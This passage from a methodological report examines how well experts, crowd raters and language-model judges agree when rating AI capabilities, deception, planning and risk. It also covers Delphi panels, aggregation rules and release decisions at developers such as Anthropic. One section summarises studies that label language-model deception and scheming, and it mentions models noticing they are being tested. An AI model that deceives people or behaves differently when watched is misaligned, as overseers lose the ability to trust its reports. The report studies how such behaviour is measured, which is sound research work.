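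For six of those nine questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. The median kappa between experts and recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 between untrained online raters and recipients. The recipients' ratings can't be treated as correct answers, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that both recipients and online raters rated generously. Even so, the experts agreed with one another much more than with the recipients, whose feelings they were estimating.

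All three experts co-authored the study, which may have raised their agreement. But they had only a brief introduction to the frameworks, and Kumar and colleagues expect structured training to raise agreement further, citing trained raters who reached an alpha of 0.73 on a different empathy scale.

### Psychiatrists and a model's case notes

Mentalization means understanding one's own or other people's behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. In *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4.1 played a therapist and questioned 15 volunteers about short stories. After each of 50 dialogues, the model wrote a profile of how the volunteer mentalized. Five psychiatrists, who did not know that an AI was involved, rated each profile from 1 to 5 on how well it matched their own reading of the dialogue and how well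 its arguments held together.

The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.60 to 0.84, depending on the aspect of mentalization. The comparable consistency figure for the experts who rated theories of consciousness was 0.19. Epifani and colleagues say their result extends to similarly trained clinicians, but they used ICC(3,1), which treats the five psychiatrists as the only raters of interest.

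The psychiatrists agreed about the quality of the profiles, but this does not show that the model understands minds. Epifani and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians respond to the form of the language, and they conclude that the model reproduces the form of reflection without the experience behind it. The scores support the claim that the model reproduces the form, but they did not test whether it lacks the experience. They are also consistent with the view that the model represents other people's beliefs.

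### Rating the task instead of the model

Raters can also score the tasks instead of the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) introduces 18 scales for how much of an ability or a kind of knowledge a task demands. The abilities include logical reasoning, modelling other minds and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and each level has a description and three example tasks.

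The researchers then compute a model's profile from its results. For each scale, they select the tasks on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Adding many more of the hardest questions would push its average below 40% but leave its ability unchanged.

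Five of the authors tested the scales on 900 tasks, 50 for each scale, with three of them rating each task. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings of a task / variance if raters picked levels at random)

Ratings picked at random from six levels have a variance of 2.92. If three raters give a task 3, 3 and 4, their ratings have a variance of 0.33, so r_WG is 0.89. If they give 2, 3 and 4, r_WG is 0.66. The average r_WG over the 18 scales was 0.83, so the raters were usually within about a level of each other. Agreement was 0.80 for recognising the limits of one's knowledge and 0.77 for modelling other minds. The lowest figure, 0.70, was for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities.

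This index measures agreement, not reliability, so it cannot be compared with kappa or the intraclass correlation. If every task received two 3s and a 4, with the 4 coming from a rater picked at random each time, r_WG would be 0.89 and reliability would be zero. The sample included at least three tasks at every level, so the ratings probably did distinguish between tasks, but the paper doesn't report a coefficient showing how well.

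The scales also contain an inconsistency that could divide raters. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve a level 4 task. Yet the paper suggests that a classic false-belief test, which most children pass by about age five, may be level 4 for modelling other minds. A rater who follows the example and one who follows the rule could give ratings several levels apart.

Rating tasks still leaves room for dispute about the model. A sceptic may accept that a task requires a person to model other minds but argue that the model solved it another way, for instance by recalling a similar puzzle. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this with a separate scale for how unusual a task is. They also found that the demand levels predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than rival methods. This is evidence that the scales are useful, which agreement between raters alone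 could not provide.

### Deception, planning and other safety labels

Researchers who study deception in language models often have people check a sample of their labels, so there are agreement figures for at least one property relevant to safety. Agreement is high when the definition requires little interpretation. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception in a game as a mismatch between the move a model announces and the move it makes. The raters, a person and a language model, only had to identify the announced move, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.90 over 12,960 trials.

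Specialists can also agree when applying more complex definitions. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts in language model deception checked 600 scenarios for invented facts, concealed risks and evasive wording. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for the model's written reasoning and 0.84 for its answers. However, kappa was only 0.55 for answers about education, which the overall figure does not show.

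In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified a model's conduct in 24 runs of a multi-player game and reached an alpha of 0.71. Most of their disputes were about whether the model or another player had first proposed a harmful plan, and whether a deceptive act still counted if the model later disclosed more. The rubric had a rule for the second question, so some of the disagreement was about how to apply the rules rather than about the model's character.

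Online raters agreed much less in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. Each of 53 transcripts had two raters, who gave the same yes/no answers 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they judged whether an automatic scorer's findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. The questions differed from those in the other studies, so the raters' lack of expertise may not be the only cause of the lower agreement.

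Two researchers in *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) agreed on 92% of the responses in one set and 90% in another. How far this agreement exceeds chance depends on how common each label was. For the first set, kappa would be 0.84 if each researcher had called half of the responses deceptive, but only 0.56 if each had called 90% of them deceptive.

There is less evidence for labels closer to goal-directedness. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model labelled what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. The person marked 11 steps as planning and the model marked 22, but by our calculation they had only seven of these in common. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The study had only one human rater, so we can't tell from it whether two people would have agreed more closely.

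By contrast, evaluators can nearly always tell whether a model refused a request. Two evaluators in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) agreed perfectly on refusals for all six models and three languages, but their kappas for whether a response was harmful ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

None of these studies measured agreement on whether a model knows that it is being tested. Raters would probably agree on whether a transcript contains a remark such as "this looks like a test", but they would find it harder to agree on whether a model that makes no such remark has noticed the test, or whether noticing it changed the model's behaviour.

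Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism that high agreement would not answer. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers studying scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

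In a famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. Two observers could agree on which signs she made but disagree about whether she was naming the swan or commenting separately on the water and the bird. Researchers who score every transcript in a fixed set, including the dull ones, no longer depend on anecdotes, but they still need experiments to choose between interpretations like these.

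### Building and testing a rubric

A good rubric item is about something a transcript can show. This invented item covers what an agent does after an action fails, which is one part of planning.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats the failed action or gives up | Requests the same locked file five times |
| 1 | Tries something that could not reach the goal | Opens an unrelated folder |
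| 2 | Tries another route that could reach the goal | Looks for a backup copy of the file |
| 3 | Also changes later steps that depended on the failed one | Finds an old copy and updates its figures before using them |
| Cannot score | No action fails | |

The rubric's examples should include borderline cases, because raters seldom need help with obvious ones. For instance, the rubric should give a score for an agent that requests a locked file four times before looking for a backup copy.

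Raters then practise together on transcripts that will not count towards the result. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), two annotators tagged eight stories together, then independently scored 64 others for the presence of 17 story elements. Training does not always make up for a lack of expertise. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, online raters who had up to an hour of training with feedback still did not match the experts' level of agreement, even on whether a message explored someone's experiences.

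After practising, two or more raters score a new batch without talking to each other, and the organiser reads every disagreement. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, for example, human raters and an automatic scorer disagreed on a question about whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted offers made at any point in the conversation, while the raters consistently stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. The scorer followed the wording, but the raters had a reasonable idea of the question's purpose, so the organiser would have to decide which reading was intended and rewrite the question.

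The organiser should measure the revised rubric's reliability on transcripts that nobody has discussed. In a well-known dataset of machine-written summaries, kappa between experts rose from 0.41 in the first round of ratings to 0.71 in the second. Such a rise is evidence of a more reliable rubric only if the second round uses new items, because raters who rescore items they disagreed about may simply shift their scores towards each other's.

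A small batch of transcripts gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If two raters agree on 20 of 25 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 61% to 91%. If they agree on 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The batch should also include some transcripts twice, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did with five questions, to check whether each rater scores the same transcript consistently.

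The researchers who tested the general scales usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 tasks on one scale. At that speed, one person would need between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to rate all 16,108 tasks in their collection on 18 scales. Long transcripts take longer. An expert who checked one 16-round interaction for *LH-Deception* (2025) needed three hours, so having two experts score 100 such interactions would take 600 hours in total.

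### When raters agree on a surface feature

An organiser who keeps revising a rubric until the raters agree may end up measuring something other than the intended property. Even the item about failed actions has this weakness. An agent could earn a 2 because its developers programmed it to look for backup copies, and raters would agree on that score even if they disagreed about whether the behaviour was planning.

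The deception studies show the same trade-off. A mismatch between a model's announced and actual moves is easy to score, but it can also result from a mistake or a change of plan. *LH-Deception* used a more detailed standard that separates arithmetic slips from deliberate falsification. Its language-model judge and human expert disagreed on one of 16 rounds, in which the model under test proposed a threshold that was not in its source. The judge labelled this falsification, while the expert considered it a harmless suggestion. A rubric that left out intent would avoid such disputes, but intent is the reason many people worry about deception.

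Scoring an act separately from its interpretation can help readers see where raters disagree. Raters might first score whether a statement was false, then whether the model had the correct information, and finally how likely it is that the model was trying to mislead. They may agree about what happened in the transcript but disagree on the last item, which requires them to interpret it.

### Language models as raters

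Language models can score thousands of transcripts at little cost, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the empathy study, the median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a language model marked deceptive acts in 48 logs. Kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and the model.

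The empathy comparison favours Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' scores, which contains less noise than any one expert's. A fair test would also compare each expert with the median of the others. The tests of the general scales have a similar problem, because they compared GPT-4o with a consensus that the human raters had reached after discussion. In the empathy study, Gemini also did badly at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which might be the judgement that matters most. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51.

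A language model may also give different verdicts on the same material from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times with the same material and instructions. When the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56, and Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Newer models may be more consistent.

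Developers can make a model's answers repeatable by turning off the randomness in how it picks words, but this does not improve its judgment. On the summaries, Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.2% with the randomness off and averaged 79.4% for a single run with it on. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy to 80.6%, so an organiser would do better to keep the variation, report it and combine several runs.

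Agreement between different models varies widely. Three models that received identical prompts for *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had an average kappa of only 0.118. The two strongest independent judges in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reached 0.80 on whether responses were deceptive, but the paper states that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody has a true label for those responses.

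High agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement between independent people, because models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, they will all be right in 51.2% of cases and all be wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is correct about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous but only 80% are correct, the same as for a single judge.

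Organisers can check for errors that the models share by including items with known answers, such as transcripts in which they have planted an impossible step. They can also add reflective phrases to a transcript without changing what the agent does. If every model then gives the transcript a higher score for planning, their agreement partly reflects style. The judge models should come from different developers and should not include the model under test. People still need to score a random sample of the transcripts, including some on which all the models agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that all the models make.

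## Choosing a panel, letting it deliberate and combining its answers

An organiser who has clear definitions, shared evidence and a rubric still has to decide who gives the ratings, whether the raters talk to each other, and how to combine their answers. Each decision can change the result even if no expert learns anything new about the model.

### Recruiting

The easiest way to raise agreement is to invite people who already agree. In the survey of thirteen experts on theories of consciousness, the reliability of a single expert was 0.16. Three of them, experts a, f and l, happened to rate the theories similarly. For those three alone, we calculate that T is 3.11, R is zero and E is 3.34, so reliability is 3.11 / (3.11 + 3.34), or 0.48. An organiser who recruited only these three would have reported three times the reliability with the same questions.

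This can happen by accident, because experts recommend people they know. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, looked for computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Of the 170 it approached, 119 were recommended by experts already on the project. Only 44 replied, 34 of them referrals, and 18 completed the survey. Payment helped, as more than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

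Open invitations have a different bias. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts, partly through a self-nomination form. They warn that people who volunteer this way may worry more about AI than other experts do.

The mix of fields also matters, because researchers from different fields gave different verdicts in the surveys. The organiser should decide how many places each field gets before sending invitations, and publish the results by field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), one round of a recurring survey about AI progress, lists its 277 experts as 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. For a panel about cognition, psychologists, philosophers and researchers on animal minds would be better choices than economists.

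Few people know every relevant field. Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters. This kept out uninformed answers but made the scores harder to compare, because different people rated different risks. A panel rating four properties of a few models could instead ask everyone to rate every item and mark those outside their field.

The thirteen-expert survey suggested that averaging ratings takes about 22 experts to reach a reliability of 0.8, but a discussion works better with far fewer people. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues note that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. Twenty experts could therefore rate alone and then talk in four groups of five.

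The organiser should ask each expert, before showing them any evidence, how likely it is that any computer could have the property, how likely it is that the best current model has it, and who pays them. Readers can then see whether ratings vary with prior beliefs or employer. Saeri and colleagues limited the influence of individual interests by collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate. Anonymity protects experts from their employers' displeasure, but it doesn't correct the average if much of the panel has the same interest.

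Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers simulate them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives language models different expert personas and has another model summarise their views between rounds. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found such work promising because simulated estimates had correlated highly with human ones. However, a simulated panel asked about the cognition of language models would be judging systems like itself. It seems better suited to rehearsing an exercise, since the organiser can change a single instruction and run the exercise again.

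### How Delphi and IDEA work

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. This repeats until the panel reaches a consensus or completes the planned number of rounds. Since members don't know who said what, they should find it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

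Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For ratings on a five-point scale, they counted a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it. When experts rated how vulnerable groups were to each risk, 81% of the items with a median of 5 met this standard, but only 14% of those with a median of 3 did. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because experts who wanted to give a score above 5 could not. A panel on planning might similarly agree about a scripted chatbot and a conventional planning program but not about the language models in between.

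The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. Experts first study the material and make private estimates. They then see each other's estimates and reasons, discuss them with a facilitator, and privately estimate again. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

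Hemming, Walshe and colleagues applied the method to natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), and AI researchers have since adopted it. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. This records uncertainty well but takes a lot of work, since one scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert.

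### When discussion helps and when it produces conformity

Discussion helps most when experts have misread the question or know different things. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group using a language model would succeed at one step of a cyberattack, given the hardest benchmark puzzle the model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%. For the easiest puzzle, one expert answered 75%, while the other two in the group answered about 25%. After five minutes of discussion, the first expert lowered the estimate to 30%. The expert may have corrected a misunderstanding or given way to the majority.

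The results for a harder puzzle look more like conformity. Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two groups and gave both the same material.

| | First estimates | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group means (our calculation) | 18 points | 25 points |

Disagreement almost disappeared within each group, but the groups moved further apart. Group A concluded that a model that solves hard puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, while Group B concluded that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to messy real work. With only five experts, the gap may be partly due to chance, but either group alone would have looked like a consensus. An organiser who runs at least two separate groups can check whether they reach the same answer.

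Evidence from other fields is more encouraging. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, whose authors helped to develop IDEA, reports that the method has produced accurate predictions of which research findings will replicate. In both cases, the predictions could eventually be checked against outcomes. Nobody can yet check in this way whether a language model has a world model, so nobody can tell whether a panel judging that question became more accurate as its members converged.

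Critics object to the pursuit of consensus itself. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises committees and Delphi for "forcing agreement", and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that a numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent. But Delphi panels do not always reach consensus. In a study for *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), 19 of 48 items had no consensus after the second round, and 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third. The experts may have held firm opinions, or they may not have wanted to fill in the form again.

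The OECD project ran into the second problem. Its experts completed a survey, met online for three hours and could then revise their answers. During the meetings they often described how they would change their ratings, but none of them did so afterwards. Kappa was generally low, although the discussions showed that the experts broadly agreed about what AI could do. Some had rated the narrow ability to answer the given questions, while others had treated the questions as samples of a wider skill. The organiser should therefore collect the second ratings before the meeting ends, as Murray and colleagues did.

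### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. In this method, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community.

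The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's figure was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

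The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Yet both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in most economically relevant areas by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% and 88%).

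The subject was risk, not cognition, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the result does not show how a panel on planning would behave. Such a panel has the advantage of being able to agree on an experiment and run it within weeks instead of waiting until 2030. Disagreement about consciousness, or about whether agency requires a living body, could be as persistent as it was about risk.

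In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds. That knowledge may be more useful to a rating exercise than a compromise score.

### How a question can misreport experts

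For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. In November 2025, the researchers reported this as a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would best match that scenario, though they had not asked for that probability.

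*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an online critique, explains the difference with a volcano. When asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, a sensible person would answer close to 0% or 100%, because the volcanologists will know whether it has. Two people who put the chance of an eruption at 49% and 51% might therefore answer 0% and 100%.

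The blogger titotal worked through the panel's question in more detail. In a version of that example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is (0.23 × 90) + (0.77 × 20), or about 36%, so a reader who took the answer as a probability would overstate the expert's belief by 13 points. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

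The Institute corrected the report but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. An organiser asking about world models could use the same approach, since nobody can score the direct question. However, "What share of experts will say that this model has a world model?" measures beliefs about experts as well as about the model. Titotal recommends asking experts for their own probability first and for their prediction about the panel separately.

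Further rounds do not necessarily fix a faulty question. One of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues was harm to AI systems, but the scale described only harm to people and institutions. Experts interpreted the item differently despite the feedback, and the researchers left it out of their main figures. They caution that its low ratings do not mean experts considered the risk unimportant.

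### Mean, median or separate camps

The rule for combining answers matters little when the answers form one cluster, but it matters a lot when they form two. Suppose each participant in the adversarial collaboration had given their group's final median as their answer, and the organiser had then recruited one more person.

| Rule (our calculation) | One extra sceptic | One extra concerned participant |
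|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Median | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean of the log odds, turned back into a probability | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Each camp separately | 0.12% and 20% | 0.12% and 20% |

The median matches the larger camp's view, so a single invitation can change it more than a hundredfold. The mean hardly changes, but it is a figure that nobody on the panel believes. Averaging log odds gives more influence to probabilities very close to 0% or 100%, so the result is closer to the sceptics' estimates. Only the last row shows that the panel was split between two opinions.

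The median works well when people's errors differ and partly cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions for *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that taking the median improved accuracy over individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. The median is therefore a sensible default for a question such as how many of 100 new problems a model will solve.

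To report camps separately, the organiser has to define them before seeing the ratings, because splitting any set of numbers at the middle produces a high camp and a low camp even if there is no real division. It is better to group experts by their recorded prior beliefs or by the definition each one accepts. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) takes a related approach to forecasts. It presents four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating progress, and describes all of them as plausible instead of merging them into one.

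The organiser should also publish how unsure each expert was, because an average doesn't show whether the experts were unsure or disagreed with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their experts' forecasts.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who do well on check questions, whose answers only the analysts know or will find out. As *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains, experts usually give three figures for each quantity and each check question: a best estimate that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

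If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 check questions one correct answer should fall below their low value, nine between the low value and the best estimate, nine between the best estimate and the high value, and one above the high value. The method scores each expert by the probability that the correct answers would deviate from this pattern at least as much as they did if the expert's stated ranges were right. We calculated this score for three invented experts, using the usual chi-square approximation.

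| Expert | Below the low value | Low value to best estimate | Best estimate to high value | Above the high value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

B's ranges are slightly too narrow and C's are far too narrow. A second score rewards informative answers, because an expert could avoid surprises by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, so if A and B were equally informative, A would count ten times as much as B. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* states that experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight.

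A question such as "Does this model have self-knowledge?" cannot be a check question, because there is no answer key. The nearest substitute is to ask experts to predict results on unseen tests, which fits the method well. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease* describes the ideal check question as one whose answer is unknown when experts respond but becomes known later. An organiser could prepare 20 new sets of 100 tasks, ask experts how many tasks in each set a named model will solve, and then run the model.

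The resulting weights would be a good guide to whose predictions of behaviour to trust, but they might be little help in judging whose interpretation is right. In the forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it could not show which side to believe. Similarly, experts who predict a model's scores equally well may still disagree about whether it plans. Performance weights could also give engineers who test models every day most of the influence over a question that is partly philosophical.

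The organiser can limit this problem by using the weights only for questions similar to the check questions. Experts who predict test scores well would get more weight on questions about behaviour, and those who predict the results of experiments inside the network would get more weight on questions about mechanisms. When the question is what the behaviour or mechanism amounts to, it is safer to report each camp's answer separately.

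Check questions are useful even when the answers aren't weighted, because they can reveal an error that the whole panel shares. In the tournament's 2022 forecasts, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually occurred on four tests of AI ability, and specialists gave 24.6%. A panel whose estimates are too low on most check questions probably underestimates the model elsewhere too, however closely its members agree.

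### The OECD's capability ratings

The OECD project changed its questions and instructions several times, but its experts never reached adequate numerical agreement. Baret and colleagues report that the project therefore turned to benchmarks and other direct tests of AI, which experts helped to choose and interpret. That work led to the AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, which rate AI on nine scales, including language, social interaction and creativity. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches all aspects of the human ability.

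The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The ratings depend most on expert judgment for abilities that lacked good tests, such as social interaction and creativity. The technical report contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the public release.

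CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* gives the example of GPT-4o, which was rated level 3 for language. The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they describe models that are now two years old. Other work already uses the indicators, including an OECD (2026) paper that estimates which occupations are most exposed to AI.

The OECD planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026 on abilities that public tests do not cover. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists two priorities for that year, updating the indicators and linking them to job tasks, but does not mention the survey. Such a survey could report how many experts would choose each level, which a single rating of 3 does not show.

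## What disagreement means for governance that relies on expert judgment

A regulator, or a company deciding whether to release a model, has to act on one answer even when experts disagree. That answer often comes from a few people, so it can depend on who they happen to be.

### How often two panels would contradict each other

Suppose 58% of experts would say that a particular model lacks planning, and the rest would say that it can plan. (In the survey of 303 researchers, 58% marked planning as something current models lack.) An organiser picks five experts at random and takes a vote. The probability that at least three of them say the model lacks planning is

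10 × 0.58³ × 0.42² + 5 × 0.58⁴ × 0.42 + 0.58⁵ = 0.3442 + 0.2376 + 0.0656 = 0.6474

About 65% of such panels would find that the model cannot plan, and 35% that it can. Two panels would contradict each other about 46% of the time (2 × 0.647 × 0.353), compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

| Share of experts who would say "lacks planning" | Two panels of 5 disagree | Two panels of 25 disagree |
|---|---|---|
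| 58% | 46% | 33% |
| 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 90% | 2% | Almost never |

Our calculations assume that the organiser draws each expert independently. Larger panels soon agree with each other when experts are split 70–30, but increasing panel size helps much less when the split is 58–42. With that closer split, two panels of 101 members each would still disagree about 10% of the time.

Real panels may contradict each other less often than this if their organisers recruit from the same circle, because both panels will then lean the same way whether or not the field does. Discussion can also hide an initial split, so a regulator who receives two unanimous reports with opposite conclusions cannot tell whether both panels started out almost evenly divided.

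### Where these judgments carry decisions

Several public processes now depend on experts judging what AI models can do. The ones below concern capabilities and their risks. Assessments of whether a model has welfare are discussed later.

| Process | Who judges | What they judge | Is disagreement on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, mainly from its staff's daily use | Whether the model could replace the company's researchers | No count of opinions |
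| Chemical and biological reviews of the same model | Specialists from inside and outside the company | How much the model helps an expert | Yes, rating by rating |
| Staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 Anthropic employees | Whether the model could soon do an entry-level researcher's job | Yes, but the headline result left it out |
| EU scientific panel, appointed June 2026 | Up to 60 independent experts | Systemic risks and the classification of models | The rules require published opinions, not vote counts |
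| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Independent auditors | Large AI developers | Too early to say |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About 100 experts | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | In words, without counts |

### A developer's own staff

Anthropic has a policy with a threshold for models that could take over AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and reports the decision in the system card it publishes with each release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold among recent policy changes.

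In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had examined a version of the model in September. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's decision about biological weapons but disputed the one about AI research, and called such assessments "a function of vibes".

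The September decision had a similar basis. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the most significant factor was that staff had used the model extensively in their own work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic collected examples of the model's failures, such as stating guesses as facts and repeating actions that were not working. But in explaining the decision, Anthropic did not say how many staff members' views it had considered or whether any of them disagreed.

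The same document shows that more detail is possible. For the chemical and biological reviews, Anthropic plotted every expert's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. This large disagreement did not affect the decision, because the threshold concerns models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist, and no expert gave a rating that high.

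The fullest record of a staff survey comes from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is the original source for the survey, which METR examined closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

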